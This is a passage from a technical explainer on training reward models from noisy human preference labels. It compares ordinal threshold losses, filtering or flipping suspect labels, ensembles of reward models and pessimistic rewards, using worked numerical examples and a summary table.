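A loss with fixed thresholds treats near ties very differently from the usual loss. For a single label, it is lowest when the gap s is in the middle of the label's band. A label of "about equal", with a band from −1 to 1, therefore pulls the gap towards zero, and a label of "slightly better", with a band from 1 to 3, pulls it towards 2. Only the highest grade, whose band has no upper limit, pushes the responses apart without end, whereas every label does so under a margin loss, even one with a margin of zero.

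The thresholds need a penalty on their size, because without one the scores and thresholds could grow without limit. The paper proves that if the model has placed every training gap in the correct band, scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss further.

The researchers tested the method with three base models and two benchmarks on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets of human preferences graded on a seven-point scale. The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest average in seven of the twelve comparisons. With Llama on HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for margins. With Zephyr on the same data, it scored 76.8%, below the 80.7% for simple soft labels.

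The number of errors on RewardBench fell from 433 with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss to 282, and the average score gap on misranked pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The smaller gap matters more for policy training, but it depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by eight would shrink the gap just as much without correcting any errors, and the penalty on thresholds may have reduced the scale.

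The method also predicts preference strength only roughly. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and was within one grade 72.5% of the time. A second version of the loss, which sums a penalty for each threshold on the wrong side of the gap, usually did worse.

Shifting every label by one grade hardly affected RewardBench accuracy, because the thresholds can move to compensate. A bias towards long answers changes the grades of only some pairs, so moving the thresholds can't correct for it.

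### Removing suspect pairs

Some methods ignore doubtful labels instead of correcting them. SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues developed alongside their Cleanlab estimates, does this with partial optimal transport. Ordinary optimal transport matches every item in one set with items in another so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here the sets are the recorded labels and the reward model's predictions. The partial version matches only a chosen share and leaves out the items that match worst, so training can ignore labels that conflict with the rest of the data.

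The developer must decide how many labels to remove, and Cleanlab's estimate of 39% for HH-RLHF may be far too high. Removing too many distorts the rest, as a simplified example shows. Suppose half of the labels come from near ties with a gap of 0.1, half come from clear pairs with a gap of 2, and nobody makes a mistake. A filter removes the 20% of labels with the highest loss. These include every vote for the worse response in the clear pairs, which make up 6% of the data. The other 14% are votes for the slightly worse response in near ties. After filtering, the labels on the near ties imply a gap of 1.0 instead of 0.1, and the labels on the clear pairs all favour the better response.

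This filter ranks labels only by their loss. SelectiveRM's matching is more elaborate and might remove different labels, but no method can determine from a single label whether the annotator made a mistake or actually preferred the chosen response.

A stricter approach is to keep only pairs with a large gap on which several reward models agree. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this can be too strict. Their ten models disagreed most about the size of the gap at the two extremes, including for the strongest preferences. Training on the strongest tenth alone also gave worse results than training on some weaker tenths, apparently because the reward model quickly learned superficial patterns.

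Filtering can remove minority views along with mistakes. In the satay example, a filter that learns from the majority would flag the labels from people cooking for someone with an allergy as errors. Filtering also removes the close pairs a reward model needs to learn small advantages, such as the benefit of a worked example.

One reply is that filtered data work better. In Liu and colleagues' checks, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the final filter kept and with 92% of those it reversed. The Ties score on RewardBench 2 also rose, from 74.1 for an older Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B to 81.2 for the new one, while the overall score rose from 73.1 to 84.1. But the training data changed in many other ways, and the Ties prompts have factual answers, so the higher Ties score doesn't answer the objection about minority views. Liu and colleagues say that their protocol may not fully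 capture such views and that some discarded pairs may be useful.

When annotators can't choose between two responses, keeping the pair with an "about equal" label seems better than deleting it. The label would train the reward model to score the two wordings about equally. This wouldn't help with the satay recipes, where both groups have clear preferences.

### Averaging several reward models

Developers can also leave the labels unchanged and allow for errors in the reward model's scores. The usual method is to train several reward models separately and use them as an ensemble. Averaging their scores cancels some of the errors, and the spread between the scores indicates how uncertain they are.

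The pair about a running routine shows how much this could help. The ten gaps had a standard deviation of 0.22. At β = 0.05, a single reward model with an error of that size would multiply the odds of one clarifying question over the other by 81. If the ten errors were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.07, and an error of that size would multiply the odds by 4.

However, these models all learned from the same labels. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with standard deviation b and an independent part with standard deviation s. The average of M members then has an error variance of

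b² + s²/M.

If b and s are both 0.1, the standard deviation of the error falls from 0.14 with one model to 0.105 with the average of ten, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.1. The spread among the models reflects only the independent part of the error, so a developer relying on it would estimate the standard deviation of the average's error at 0.03, less than a third of its true value.

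If all the reward models in an ensemble learned the same bias from the labels, such as a bias towards long answers, it doesn't show up in the spread of their scores.

Liu and colleagues found a practical example when they compared filters. They used different reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse, then asked people whether they agreed:

| Reward models used as the filter | Agreement on kept labels | Agreement on reversed labels |
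|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Gold and best first-stage models | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two older models was no better than using the larger one alone. The better labels used to train the gold model helped far more than adding a similar model. To find a bias that the models share, developers need evidence from outside the ensemble, such as test pairs that differ in length but not in quality.

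### Pessimistic rewards

Developers can also use the spread of an ensemble's scores to lower the reward for uncertain responses. In the earlier example, training at β = 0.05 raised the share of explanations with analogies from 50% to 82% only because the errors in their scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.05 for explanations without analogies.

For Gaussian errors with standard deviation s, subtracting s²/(2β) from each score cancels this effect exactly. The penalty is 0.1 for analogies and 0.025 for plain explanations, and each group keeps its 50% share. But the policy still favours overscored analogies over underscored ones, because all analogies receive the same penalty. A larger penalty would make the policy avoid analogies just because the reward models disagree about them.

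Developers could instead train the reward model itself to be pessimistic. One way is to add this term to its loss:

λ · (average score of the policy's responses − average score of the reference policy's responses).

The reward model and the policy are then trained in turn. Whenever the policy produces a high-scoring response, this term lowers the score unless the labels support it. In principle, a reward model trained this way could replace the KL penalty.

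For A and B, suppose the reference policy writes each half of the time and the trained policy, with no KL penalty, always writes whichever scores higher. If a share q of many labels favours A, the reward model's best gap satisfies

σ(gap) = q − λ/2,

or is zero if the right-hand side falls below one half. With λ = 0.05, the gap in the near tie disappears, while the gap between A and C falls only from 2 to 1.8.

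This suits near ties better than a uniform penalty does, because it removes small gaps and keeps most of each large one. It also removes small systematic biases, such as a bias towards length that adds 0.1 to the reward. But it would also remove the real benefit of a worked example if that were equally small, and a bias worth 1 would remain. When the gap is exactly zero, nothing in the reward prevents the policy from drifting towards one of the two answers, so a developer who wants variety would still need another form of regularisation.

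The calculation also assumes many labels for each pair. With only one label, q is 0 or 1, and λ = 0.05 would allow a gap of 3.7. In that case, the method needs either evidence from similar pairs or a much larger λ, which would also weaken clear preferences.

The table sets each remedy against the four problems it might have to solve.

| Remedy | Random flips | Near ties | Systematic bias | Real disagreement |
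|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several labels per pair | Corrects many on clear pairs | Identifies them, but measures small gaps slowly | No effect | Can reveal it |
| Human checking with guidelines and tools | Corrects many | Often discards the pair | Can reduce known biases, but may add the guidelines' own | May suppress minority views |
| "About equal" and graded answers, with an ordinal loss | Limits the effect of most single labels | Gives them a finite target | Absorbs only a uniform shift in grades | Averages it |
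| Margins based on strength | Can enlarge the error | Helps only if close pairs get margins near zero | Can enlarge it | Can enlarge the majority's lead |
| Flipping or removing suspect labels | Corrects or removes many | Can exaggerate the gap | Can reinforce a bias the filter has learned | Can erase the minority |
| Averaging reward models | Reduces errors that differ between models | Reduces variation from training | No effect if all models share it | No effect |
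| Pessimistic rewards | Reduces their effect on uncertain scores | Can remove small gaps, real or spurious | Can remove small biases, but not large ones | Can hide weak majorities |
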